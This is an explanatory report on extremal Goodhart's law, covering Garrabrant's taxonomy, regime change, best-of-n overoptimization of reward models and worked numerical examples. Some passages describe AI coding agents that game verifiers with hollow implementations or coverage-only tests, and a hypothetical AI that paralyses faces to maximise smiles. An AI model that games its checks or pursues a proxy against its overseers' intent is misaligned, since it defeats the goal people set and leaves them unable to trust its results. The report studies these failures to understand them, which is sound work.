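# Extremal Goodhart: how the link between a measure and a goal changes at extreme values

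## Measures, goals and the four ways they come apart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks a goal over the measure's ordinary range but stops tracking it once someone pushes the measure to an extreme. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, introduced the term in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) with an example from basketball. Taller people tend to be better at the game, so a scout who knows nothing else about two strangers does well to pick the taller one. The same rule, applied to everyone on record, selects Robert Wadlow, who measured 2.72 m in June 1940. Wadlow needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. His enlarged pituitary gland produced abnormally high levels of growth hormone, according to Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow*, and he died at 22 after a badly fitted brace caused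 a septic blister.

In this example, height is the *measure* (M), the quantity that the scout observes and selects for. Basketball ability is the *goal* (G), what the scout wants. Papers on machine learning also call M the proxy, the metric or the proxy reward, and G the true reward. The *base distribution* consists of the options that occur before anyone optimizes, here the general population, from which the scout learned that height helps. *Optimization pressure* is the strength of the selection. Choosing the tallest person on record applies far more of it than choosing the taller of two strangers. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model this pressure with a cutoff c. A decision-maker who cannot act on G directly accepts only states of the world where M is at least c, and raising c increases the pressure.

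### Applying pressure and measuring it

When the options are the outputs of a language model, the measure is often a *reward model*, which developers train on human or synthetic judgements to score those outputs. Developers use the score because asking people to check every answer for helpfulness or accuracy would cost too much, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* explains. The score at best correlates with quality in use, as Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models from human feedback.

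*Best-of-n* sampling is the simplest way to optimize against such a score. It draws n outputs from the base distribution, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing n optimizes more strongly without changing the model that writes the outputs. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

*KL divergence* measures how far an optimized distribution has moved from the base distribution. It is the average, over the optimized distribution, of the logarithm of each output's probability after optimization divided by its probability before. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. For instance, sampling only from the top 1 per cent of the base distribution gives a KL divergence of −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats.

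For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The growth is logarithmic, so best-of-n soon becomes an expensive way to press harder: going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats.

The formula assumes that no two draws ever tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a counterexample, in effect a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. Equal divergences also don't mean equal optimization pressure across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve performance on the goal and to damage it, and they advise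 against comparing the two methods by KL. KL works well as a measure within a single method, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still measures optimization effort as a KL budget.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general warning about such measures is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate whose past relationship with nominal incomes looked most stable. Britain changed its approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the results troublesome. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that had become targets. That year Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity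 will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), reprinted by a blog on central banking, that this was a throwaway line based on limited observation and that he never expected people to use it seriously. People did use it seriously, often in a shorter wording from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

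Several different things can make either sentence true. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) distinguishes Goodhart's idea, that statistical inference fails after the rules change, from the social scientist Donald Campbell's earlier one, that people exploit and distort an indicator once decisions depend on it. Neither idea requires extreme values. Goodhart's monetary relationships failed when central banks targeted them, and he does not tie the failure to an unusually large money supply. Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms into four types in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more formally the next year. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell discussed, because nobody had stated the older laws formally.

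Basketball provides an example of all four. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Garrabrant writes that the best player is only 6 ft 3 in and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the measure reaches extreme values under conditions very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed its link to the goal, as with Wadlow. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when people raise a measure that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it: a person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and starts practising basketball. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the choice of measure, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

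The four types call for different responses. If simple noise is the only problem, the option with the highest measure is still the best bet, though the scout ends up with a worse player than expected from height alone. Garrabrant notes that causal failures don't occur when the decision-maker chooses among existing options by their measure and does nothing to raise it. Someone who looks for skilled players, for example, will find tall people. Extremal failures can still occur under that restriction, because they require only a search wide enough to reach the strange cases, even with no opponent and no interference with the system. Garrabrant's remedy is to settle for a high value that stops short of those cases. Real failures often mix the types. For example, an adversary can tamper with a few extreme cases more easily than with all the ordinary ones.

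Some later writers use the labels more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to AI coding agents, defines extremal Goodhart by its result: past a threshold, more optimization of the measure makes the true outcome worse. In one of its examples, an agent told to maximize test coverage writes tests that run a program's lines without checking its logic. The paper also applies the label to 2,243 recorded runs in which agents passed the verifier with hollow implementations. Because a pass ordinarily comes from working code, the conditions may well have changed in Garrabrant's sense too, but a definition by result does not require that. Noise alone can have the same result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes findings that stricter selection can lower the expected goal when the error in the measure has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, meaning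 that very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal. Seeing the goal rise and then fall as pressure increases is therefore not enough to identify extremal Goodhart without knowing why it fell.

### Extremal Goodhart and its two forms

Manheim and Garrabrant define extremal Goodhart as the case in which selecting for the measure pushes the world into a region where old relationships no longer hold. Garrabrant had earlier given two reasons to expect such regions. First, patterns tend to break at simple boundaries, and "the measure M is very large" is about as simple as a boundary gets. Second, very large values of M are rare in the base distribution, so they can coincide with small values of the goal G without much effect on the overall correlation. For example, adding Wadlow to a sample of millions of people would barely change an estimate of how height affects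 basketball ability.

The human taste for sugar is another of Garrabrant's examples. Sugar was scarce in the ancestral environment and was correlated with nutrition and survival, so humans evolved to like it. Now that people can get sugar much more easily, they eat too much of it and become less healthy.

He also gives a geometric version, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Let M and G be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, but suppose that only points within a circle of radius 5 around the origin can exist. Draw points at random and keep the one with the largest M. When that point has an M of 3, its G is typically about 2.4, and drawing more points tends to improve both until M gets close to the edge of the circle. At M = 4.5 no possible point has a G above 2.2, and at M = 5 the only possible point has a G of zero. With enough draws, the circle determines which point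 has the largest M, and the correlation no longer matters.

Manheim and Garrabrant then split extremal Goodhart according to what goes wrong at the extreme. In *model insufficiency* one relationship holds throughout, but whoever built the measure fitted it too simply. Their typical case is a low-degree polynomial that omits higher-order terms because those terms are small in the observed region. Suppose that the goal depends on some quantity x as

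G = x − x³/100,

and that all the data lie between x = −1 and x = 1. The straight line M = x then misses G by at most 0.01, and few analysts would bother with anything more complicated. An optimizer that raises M raises x, and outside the observed range the cubic term takes over. The goal peaks at about 3.8 near x = 5.8, falls back to zero at x = 10 and has dropped below −5 by x = 12, where the measure still reads a healthy 12. The curve itself never changed. Enough precise data from the middle would in principle reveal the cubic term, although a little noise easily hides an effect of that size.

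In the other form, *regime change*, the process linking the measure to the goal changes. A *regime* is a range of conditions within which one process links the two, and the *boundary* is the value of the measure, or the level of the optimizer's capability, at which a different process takes over. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as a formula with one rule for G up to the boundary and another above it. An analyst can learn the rule below the boundary perfectly and still be wrong above it. Wadlow fits this description because a pituitary disorder produced his height, while ordinary growth produced the heights in the scout's data. Studying more ordinary players would not have taught the scout what the disorder does to a person's legs.

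Sugar could be an example of either model insufficiency or regime change. If a little sugar is good for the body and a lot is bad, then "more is better" was a poor approximation to a single curve, which is model insufficiency. But sweetness in the ancestral diet presumably came mostly from foods such as fruit, which contain other nutrients, and much of it now comes from refined sugar, which does not. On this reading, a different process now produces the measure, so the regime has changed. Both readings are probably right. A better-fitted curve would account for the dose but not for the change of source, because data about fruit don't apply to soft drinks. From here on, this report covers regime change, the harder of the two problems.

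## What changes when a measure passes its usual range

Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for regime change is

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a

Here a is the boundary. The paper does not define x and y. If both are constants, G shifts by y − x at the boundary and then keeps rising with M as before, so raising M further could make up any loss from crossing it. That is hardly the failure people worry about. The paper's formula for regressional Goodhart, in which M equals G plus random noise, suggests a better reading, in which x and y are the measure's errors in the two regions. These errors can vary from case to case or depend on M. If y = a − M, G stays at a however high M goes. If y = 2(a − M), G falls by one unit for each unit M rises.

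The formula fits any relationship if it is read loosely, because G always equals M plus the difference between them. It is informative only if x and y come from different processes.

At least four changes can alter the link between a measure and a goal at extreme values. The instrument can stop working properly. The process behind the goal can change. A limit on what is possible can take effect. A new way of raising the measure, which played no part in the original data, can become available.

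### The instrument fails

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the measurement of wind speed. An anemometer may read too low once the wind exceeds the range that its makers designed it for. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model rated to 50 metres per second responds to the true wind speed w as follows:

M = w, where w ≤ 50

M = 50 + 0.2(w − 50), where w > 50

An insurer uses the readings to estimate storm damage. The causal diagram has two arrows from one cause:

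reading ← wind → damage

Up to 50, the wind gauge is exact, and the insurer can learn how much damage goes with each reading. Above 50, damage estimates based on that relationship are too low. A wind of 60 gives a reading of 52, so the insurer sets aside too little money. Wind still damages buildings in the same way, and only its effect on the reading has changed.

If an anemometer reads too low in strong winds but its reading still rises with the wind, the insurer will underestimate the wind speed but can still send its assessors to the worst-hit town first. If the needle sticks at 50, the insurer can no longer rank the towns above that level. An anemometer that reads too high when overloaded would be worse, because one that showed 80 in a wind of 55 would send the assessors to the wrong town, and a search over more towns would turn up more such instruments. A regime change therefore does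 most harm to an optimizer when the new process easily produces high values of the measure.

### The process behind the goal changes

A change of regime can also occur when every instrument works perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant's second example is the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. In this layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, friction with the ground slows the air, and wind tends to strengthen with height as friction has less effect. Above it, friction matters little, and the wind depends mainly on large-scale weather.

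Let M be the height of a tethered wind turbine, G the wind speed that it meets, and H the top of the boundary layer. Then

G = f(M) + error, where M ≤ H

G = g(M, weather) + error, where M > H

With enough data from below H, a designer can learn f to any desired precision. Suppose H is 1,000 m, the average wind there is 10 metres per second, and f adds 1 metre per second with every doubling of height. Extending f to 4,000 m gives a prediction of 12 metres per second. The true figure might be 5 or 20, because the friction that gave f its shape has almost no influence at that height.

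With the extra height, the designer no longer has a reason to expect any particular result. Nothing in this example makes the height harmful, and the result might even be a pleasant surprise.

### Limits on what is possible start to bind

Garrabrant's circle, outside which no point can exist, is an example of a limit that has no effect until M is large. A closer link between measure and goal does not prevent the failure. Keep the radius at 5, but raise the correlation between M and G from the earlier 0.8 to 0.9. A point can exist only if

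M² + G² ≤ 25

For ordinary values of M, the best prediction is G = 0.9M. At M = 2, this formula predicts 1.8, and the circle limits G to at most 4.6, so the limit hardly matters. At M = 4, the same formula predicts 3.6, but G can be at most 3. At M = 4.9, it predicts 4.4, but G can be at most about 1.

With a correlation of 0.9, the prediction line crosses the circle at M = 5/√(1 + 0.9²), or about 3.7. With a correlation of 0.8, it crosses at 3.9. The measure with the higher correlation reaches the limit at a slightly lower M because its predicted G is higher at each high value of M, and the circle limits M and G together. The average G among the possible points at a given M turns down fairly gradually, peaking at about 3.0 near M = 3.6 and falling only to 2.8 by M = 4.

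The limit also makes extreme points rarer. About one random draw in 32,000 has an M above 4 without the circle, compared with fewer than one in a million with it. Someone who can only draw at random will take a long time to do much damage, but someone who can construct a chosen point can go straight to M = 5, where G is zero.

Scarce resources can produce the same pattern as the circle. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Because of a constraint, getting more of one attribute can require accepting less of another. The person gives a robot a measure that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises that measure for as long as it can.

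They first prove that if the robot's changes to the world settle down to a final state, every attribute that the measure omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the measure includes. This would increase the measure, so the state would not be final.

That outcome need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under those conditions, a robot optimizing any fixed measure that omits an attribute eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level, whichever attributes the measure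 includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The goal is the sum of the four, and the constraint represents limited attention and limited space on the screen:

G = A + B + C + D

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

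In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designer optimizes only two attributes, A and B, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard. Their plot shows the goal rising at first, levelling off and then falling quickly. They find an eventual loss for every pair of attributes in the measure.

Whether this decline is abrupt or gradual depends on where the system starts. For example, let M = A + B, let no attribute fall below zero, and suppose that A and B always rise together while C and D fall by equal amounts. The system starts with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, which already uses the whole budget of 100.

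| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Measure M | Goal G | Change in G per extra unit of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | +0.86 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | −6 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | falls without limit |

The goal G follows a smooth curve that turns downward and then steepens. G falls by almost 2 units over the final 0.14-unit increase in M. The total loss stays small only because nothing can fall below zero.

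Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the bend by what they call *sensitivity*, which is how much the goal gains from an attribute per unit of the constrained budget that the attribute uses. As A grows, each further unit of A takes more of the budget, and as C shrinks, giving up a unit of C releases less. A trade of C for A that was worth making at the start therefore becomes a bad one. In this version the example is closer to model insufficiency than to regime change, because the goal and the constraint stay the same throughout and the measure just leaves out two terms.

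The result is different when the system starts with resources to spare. If C = D = 5 and A = B = 1, the squares add up to only 52. The system can raise A and B without taking anything from C or D, so every unit of M adds a full unit to G. At A = B = 5 the spare resources run out. The gain from another unit of M drops abruptly from one to zero and then turns negative, although G itself does not jump. Data from below that point show no sign of the trade-off. The term "regime change" fits this case.

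The goal can also drop suddenly when an optimizer chooses between whole strategies instead of moving by small steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a terminal goal, which is worth reaching for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means. The terminal goal gives a large reward R, but an agent that goes there must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can return, so its average reward over time is low. If the measure is exact except that it assigns R/20 to the instrumental goal, the strategy with the best average measure is to stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. This happens because the error, though small compared with R, is larger than the average reward from pursuing the terminal goal.

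### A new way to raise the measure becomes available

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines programmers who give an AI the final goal of making people smile. IEET, the website of a technology-ethics institute, recounts how the AI could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile rather than tell the jokes its programmers might expect. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, adds brain chemistry as another way to bypass the things that usually make people happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had already objected to proposals for a superintelligence rewarded by human smiles.

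In this case the measure has two causes:

happiness → smiles ← control of faces

If G is happiness and Y is the amount of smiling that comes from direct control of faces, then

M = G + Y

Suppose smiles are used to measure happiness. In ordinary life, few smiles have causes unrelated to happiness. People do fake smiles, but nobody can freeze a whole population's faces into smiles, so smiles are a fair guide to happiness, and anyone who wants more of them has to please people. An optimizer that could paralyze faces this way could produce more smiles without making people happier. The paralysis would presumably make people miserable, so happiness would fall as smiles increased.

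Manheim and Garrabrant use the same diagram to discuss the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect the money. The authorities had considered only hunting as a source of dead cobras. Breeding was the Y in the diagram, a cause that was absent or constant in the system as the authorities first understood it.

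The boundary in these examples is a level of capability, and M need not be high when the AI crosses it. An AI that froze ten people's faces into smiles would produce only ten smiles, fewer than a comedian can get from an audience. The condition "capability above a" therefore fits these examples better than "M > a" in the original formula. Unlike the trade-offs of a recommender system, the change can also be sudden, because an optimizer may drop the ordinary method entirely as soon as the new one yields more.

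### What it means for a process to change

Each of these cases depends on the distinction between a correlation and the process that produces it. Economists worked out that distinction because governments wanted to act on correlations. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explains it with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relationship between throttle pressure and top speed. That relationship may be all a driver needs, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes.

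This relationship lacks what Haavelmo called *autonomy*, a term he took from his fellow Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. A relationship has little autonomy if it holds only while many other relationships also hold. The laws of friction are highly autonomous with respect to the car, because they describe some of its parts correctly whatever happens to the others.

Haavelmo makes the idea precise with a system of equations, one for each mechanism. Solving them together gives a second set of equations, which expresses each outcome in terms of outside conditions. The second set describes the existing data just as well as the first. If one mechanism changes, a new equation replaces the original one for that mechanism. The other original equations still hold, but in general every equation in the second set changes. Haavelmo calls relations that combine several mechanisms in this way *confluent*.

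Smiles correlate with happiness because happy people smile and nothing else makes many people smile. An AI that controlled people's facial muscles would leave the first fact true but make the second false, so smiles would no longer correlate with happiness.

A relation is autonomous to the extent that it would survive changes in conditions, and a close fit to the data does not show this. Haavelmo gives the example of an economist who estimates how demand depends on prices and incomes. If prices, incomes and the cost of living all happened to follow regular paths over the period, a second equation with the same form as the demand curve but different coefficients may also fit the data. It may even fit better than the usual approximation to the true curve, but it fails as soon as prices leave their old path. A relation can therefore last a long time only because the changes that would break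 it have not occurred. Finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition, and Haavelmo calls it an art.

He also concedes that autonomy is relative, since a more basic system may lie behind any system of equations. Regimes are relative in the same way. The same physical laws govern the air at every height, so a meteorologist with a complete model of the atmosphere would see one process where the turbine designer sees two. Whether a failure counts as regime change or model insufficiency therefore depends partly on the model in use. In practice, it is model insufficiency if better data from the ordinary range would have helped, as with the earlier cubic curve, and regime change if they would not have, as with the turbine.

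The American economist Robert Lucas turned Haavelmo's problem into an objection to the policy models of his day. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argues that the equations in such models describe the decisions of people who are trying to do well under the current policy. A new policy changes what is best for them, so it also changes the equations. One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers see the price in their own market but cannot tell at once whether all prices have risen or only theirs. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

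output = trend + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that k is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years, so people expect 2 per cent. A year of 4 per cent inflation then raises output to 1 per cent above trend. An economist who studies many such years finds a stable relationship and may advise the government to keep inflation at 4 per cent. But once people expect 4 per cent, inflation no longer exceeds expectations and output returns to trend. In Lucas's model, k also shrinks when the general price level becomes more volatile, because suppliers then take a high price as a sign of general inflation.

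Lucas accepts that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but he argues that this success is no evidence about what a different policy would do. His argument does not require extreme values, since 4 per cent inflation lay well within the economist's data. In both the Lucas critique and regime change, a relation with little autonomy fails. In the Lucas critique, it fails because of the new policy and people's response to it, which can occur anywhere in the range.

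### Regime change and causal Goodhart

A policy that fails at ordinary values looks much like causal Goodhart, in which people raise a measure that does not cause the goal. Notation from Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, helps to separate causal Goodhart from regime change. E(G | M = m) is the average value of the goal among cases where the measure happens to equal m. E(G | do(M = m)) is the average value of the goal when someone sets the measure to m. Setting the measure means replacing the equation that normally determines M and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl traces this procedure to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo.

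In causal Goodhart, the goal is correlated with the measure, but raising the measure does not improve the goal, even for small changes. A person who takes up basketball to grow taller gains no height from the first practice session or the hundredth. In regime change, small increases do help. Raising a wind turbine by 20 m inside the boundary layer brings more wind on average, and this relationship stops holding only at the top of the layer. This difference suggests a test in which the measure is raised gradually from an ordinary case. If the goal improves at first and stops improving only at higher values, the regime has changed. If the goal never responds, the failure is causal.

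Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their resource model, there is a region around the starting point where every gain in the measure is also a gain in the goal. The proof assumes that the measure includes the attributes with the greatest sensitivity at the starting point and weights them as the person would, and that the robot does not waste resources. Outside that region, the same robot with the same measure can do harm.

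The test works only if it specifies how someone raises the measure. Smiles are an effect of happiness, so pushing up the corners of a person's mouth does not make them happier, and by Pearl's definition the smile example fails at the first step. A joke, however, raises both smiles and happiness. Similarly, blowing on an anemometer does not make a storm, but moving to a windier place raises both the reading and the wind. Pearl makes a related point in his answer to Lucas. If a policy has side effects, the question should cover the whole intervention, including those effects, and not just the variable it was meant to move. The small step in the test should therefore use the means that produced high values in the original data.

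*Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* gives the example of someone who wants to fill a cup and uses the water level as the measure. Pouring until the water spills over the rim is a regime change. Moving the cup to catch more water and breaking it against a wall is a causal failure, which needs little optimization pressure because it comes from manipulating a new variable. The small-step test sorts the first case correctly, because adding a little water to a half-full cup is an improvement. It works less well for the second, because moving the cup a centimetre towards the wall might also have helped.

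Manheim and Garrabrant use a different rule, under which regressional and extremal failures need selection but no intervention, and causal failures begin when the decision-maker intervenes. This rule puts cases in which a measure acquires a new cause into different categories. Wadlow's pituitary disorder was such a cause, but a scout who picks him has only selected, whereas an AI that freezes faces has intervened. By their definitions, the AI's intervention is metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart, and it also counts as adversarial if the AI is an agent whose aims differ from its programmers'. Yet the diagrams for both cases show an ordinary cause of the measure on one side and a new cause on the other.

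The rule gives odd results when selection and action mix. If an engineer has a computer list a million plans and chooses the one with the most predicted smiles, this counts as mere selection until somebody carries out the plan. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* attributes this kind of overlap to how the categories are defined. Some are statistical and others refer to agents, so it is hard to show that they exclude one another, though the post acknowledges that this may be the best anyone can do.

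The label matters because it suggests a remedy. For causal failures, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing among existing options. That would not keep the engineer from choosing the plan to freeze faces, because the options already include the new cause.

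## How stronger optimization reaches the changed region

A change in the link between M and G does no harm until something produces options in the region where the link has changed. A search over many ready-made options can find one there by luck, and a larger search is more likely to do so. An agent can also get there deliberately, once it is capable enough that a new way of raising M works better than the old one.

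### Selection from many draws

Let M follow a standard normal distribution before anyone optimizes, and let

G = M, where M ≤ 4

G = M − 10, where M > 4

A single draw exceeds 4 with a probability of about 0.0000317, or once in roughly 31,600 draws. Best-of-n returns an option from the changed region whenever any of the n draws exceeds 4. Each time that happens, G is 10 lower than M. Therefore

expected G = expected highest M − 10 × P(highest M > 4)

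P(highest M > 4) = 1 − (1 − 0.0000317)ⁿ

The expected highest value of n normal draws has no exact formula, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million. It agrees with the values below to within about 0.01.

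| Draws n | KL divergence (nats) | Expected M | Chance that the winner exceeds 4 | Expected G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 0.3% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.1% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 27% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 4.38 | 96% | −5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.86 | almost 100% | −5.1 |

The KL column uses the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when the measure varies continuously and no two options share a value, as here. For a language model, which has a finite set of outputs, it is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is accurate when n² is far smaller than 1/δ.

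Expected G peaks at about 2.9 near n = 950 and falls below zero near n = 16,000. Going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 adds only 0.6 to the expected measure but raises the chance of crossing the boundary by 24 percentage points, which lowers expected G by 2.4 units.

At n = 10,000, about 73 per cent of searches end with a G of around 3.7 and the other 27 per cent end with a G of around −5.8, so hardly any end near the expected value of 1.1.

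Beyond about 180,000 draws, expected G starts to rise from its lowest point of −5.5, because almost every winner has M above 4, where G increases with M. This recovery has no practical value, because expected G returns to zero only when the expected highest M reaches 10, which takes something like 10²³ draws.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem about any goal that is bounded and never negative. Under best-of-n, the expected goal turns at most once as n increases, so it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In the threshold example, however, it turns twice. Restricting M to values between −8 and 8 and adding 8 to G would satisfy the theorem's condition on the goal without removing either turn. The theorem therefore seems to need a further assumption, perhaps that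 G itself turns at most once as M rises.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a case similar to the threshold example. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with a small language model and scored them with a reward model. For most responses they set the goal equal to the score, but within a top slice they made the goal fall as the score rose. As n, the number of draws, increased, the expected goal first rose and then fell. If the slice is the top 5 per cent, 50 draws have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one response from it. Because the researchers imposed the change themselves, the test confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence of how often real reward models fail in this way.

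*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that trained reward models can produce a similar rise and fall on mathematics problems, though noise alone could cause that pattern. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues deliberately added errors to the predictions used to score a simulated robot's candidate actions. Choosing from more candidates then worsened results on some tasks, although the average over all 60 cases still improved.

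### How far away the boundary is

As a rule of thumb, a search is likely to cross the boundary once n is comparable to 1/p, where p is the chance that one draw lies beyond it. Moving the boundary from 4 to 5 makes p about 110 times smaller, so a search needs about 110 times as many draws. The extra KL divergence is only 4.7 nats, so the boundary may be much closer for a method that changes the distribution directly.

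The method also matters at equal KL. Best-of-n does not quite get the highest expected M for a given KL divergence. The distribution that does multiplies the probability of each option by exp(λM) and rescales the total to 1, and it is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for. When M is standard normal, this shifts the whole bell curve to the right by λ, at a KL of λ²/2. In the threshold example, expected G is then

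λ − 10 × P(a draw from the shifted curve exceeds 4)

The shifted curve peaks at about 1.9, at a KL of 2.7 nats. At 5.9 nats, it gives 0.6, while best-of-n gives 2.9. The shifted curve has a higher average M than best-of-n, 3.44 against 3.24, but it is more spread out, and 29 per cent of its options lie beyond the boundary. Best-of-n's choices fall mostly in a narrower band just short of 4. At 10.5 nats, nearly all of that band has crossed the boundary, so the order reverses, with the shifted curve giving −2.6 and best-of-n −5.2.

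### A switch of strategy

Selection crosses the boundary by accident. An agent that understands its options can cross it on purpose, and then the crossing depends on what the agent is able to do. Let c be the agent's capability, and suppose that it can raise M by either of two routes:

ordinary route: M = 10c/(1 + c), and G = M

second route: M = 2c − 6, and G = −5

The ordinary route has diminishing returns and never scores more than 10. The second route scores badly for a weak agent, but its score keeps rising as the agent gets stronger. The agent takes whichever route gives the higher M.

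| Capability c | Ordinary route | Second route | Measure M | Goal G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 14.0 | −5.0 |

The switch comes where the two scores are equal, which gives c² − 7c − 3 = 0, or c of about 7.4. Both routes score about 8.8 there, so M does not jump, but G falls from 8.8 to −5. The only sign of the switch in M is a change in slope, from 0.14 per extra unit of capability just before the switch to 2 just after it.

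The agent can take the second, harmful route earlier. That route has a positive score from c = 3 onwards, but at first the ordinary route scores higher. The boundary is therefore the capability at which the harmful route begins to score higher, which can come long after the agent first becomes able to use it.

The calculation assumes that the agent compares complete strategies. An agent that improves by small steps may stay on the ordinary route past 7.4 if half-finished versions of the second route score worse than either complete route. It would then switch late, and the measure would jump as well. If it switched at c = 10, for example, M would go from 9.1 to 14.

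### The geometry of achievable behaviour

Both examples assume a rule under which G collapses. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how G can start to fall even when M and G keep the same simple form everywhere. They study Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.

They describe an agent's behaviour by a list of numbers, one for each combination of a state and an action. Each number is how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. The agent's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its combination. This holds for both the measure and the goal, so both are linear functions of the list.

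The lists that an agent can achieve form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape that can have any number of dimensions. Its corners come from policies with no randomness. With two states and two actions, the polytope is a polygon.

Within the polytope, M and G each have a direction of fastest increase. If the angle between them is zero, M and G rank all policies in the same order. If the angle is below 90 degrees, an agent that moves from the interior in M's direction also raises G until it reaches a side of the polytope. The fastest way to raise M then runs along that side, and moving that way may lower G.

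Suppose a walker is crossing a field, and let M be the distance covered to the east and G the distance covered to the north-east. Each metre walked east adds 1 to M and 0.71 to G. The walker then meets a long fence that runs 60 degrees south of east. Each metre walked along it in that direction adds 0.5 to M but takes 0.26 off G, so a walker who wants only to get further east keeps going.

A closer match between M and G could have prevented the loss. If G pointed only 20 degrees north of east, each metre along the same fence would add 0.17 to G. G can fall along a side only if the angle between M and G is larger than the angle between M and the perpendicular to that side. For this fence, the second angle is 30 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on the path of fastest increase, each new side is at least as close to perpendicular to M's direction as the one before. As optimization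 continues, the gain in M per unit of distance therefore shrinks and the risk to G grows, so G can fall on a long path even if the angle between M and G is small.

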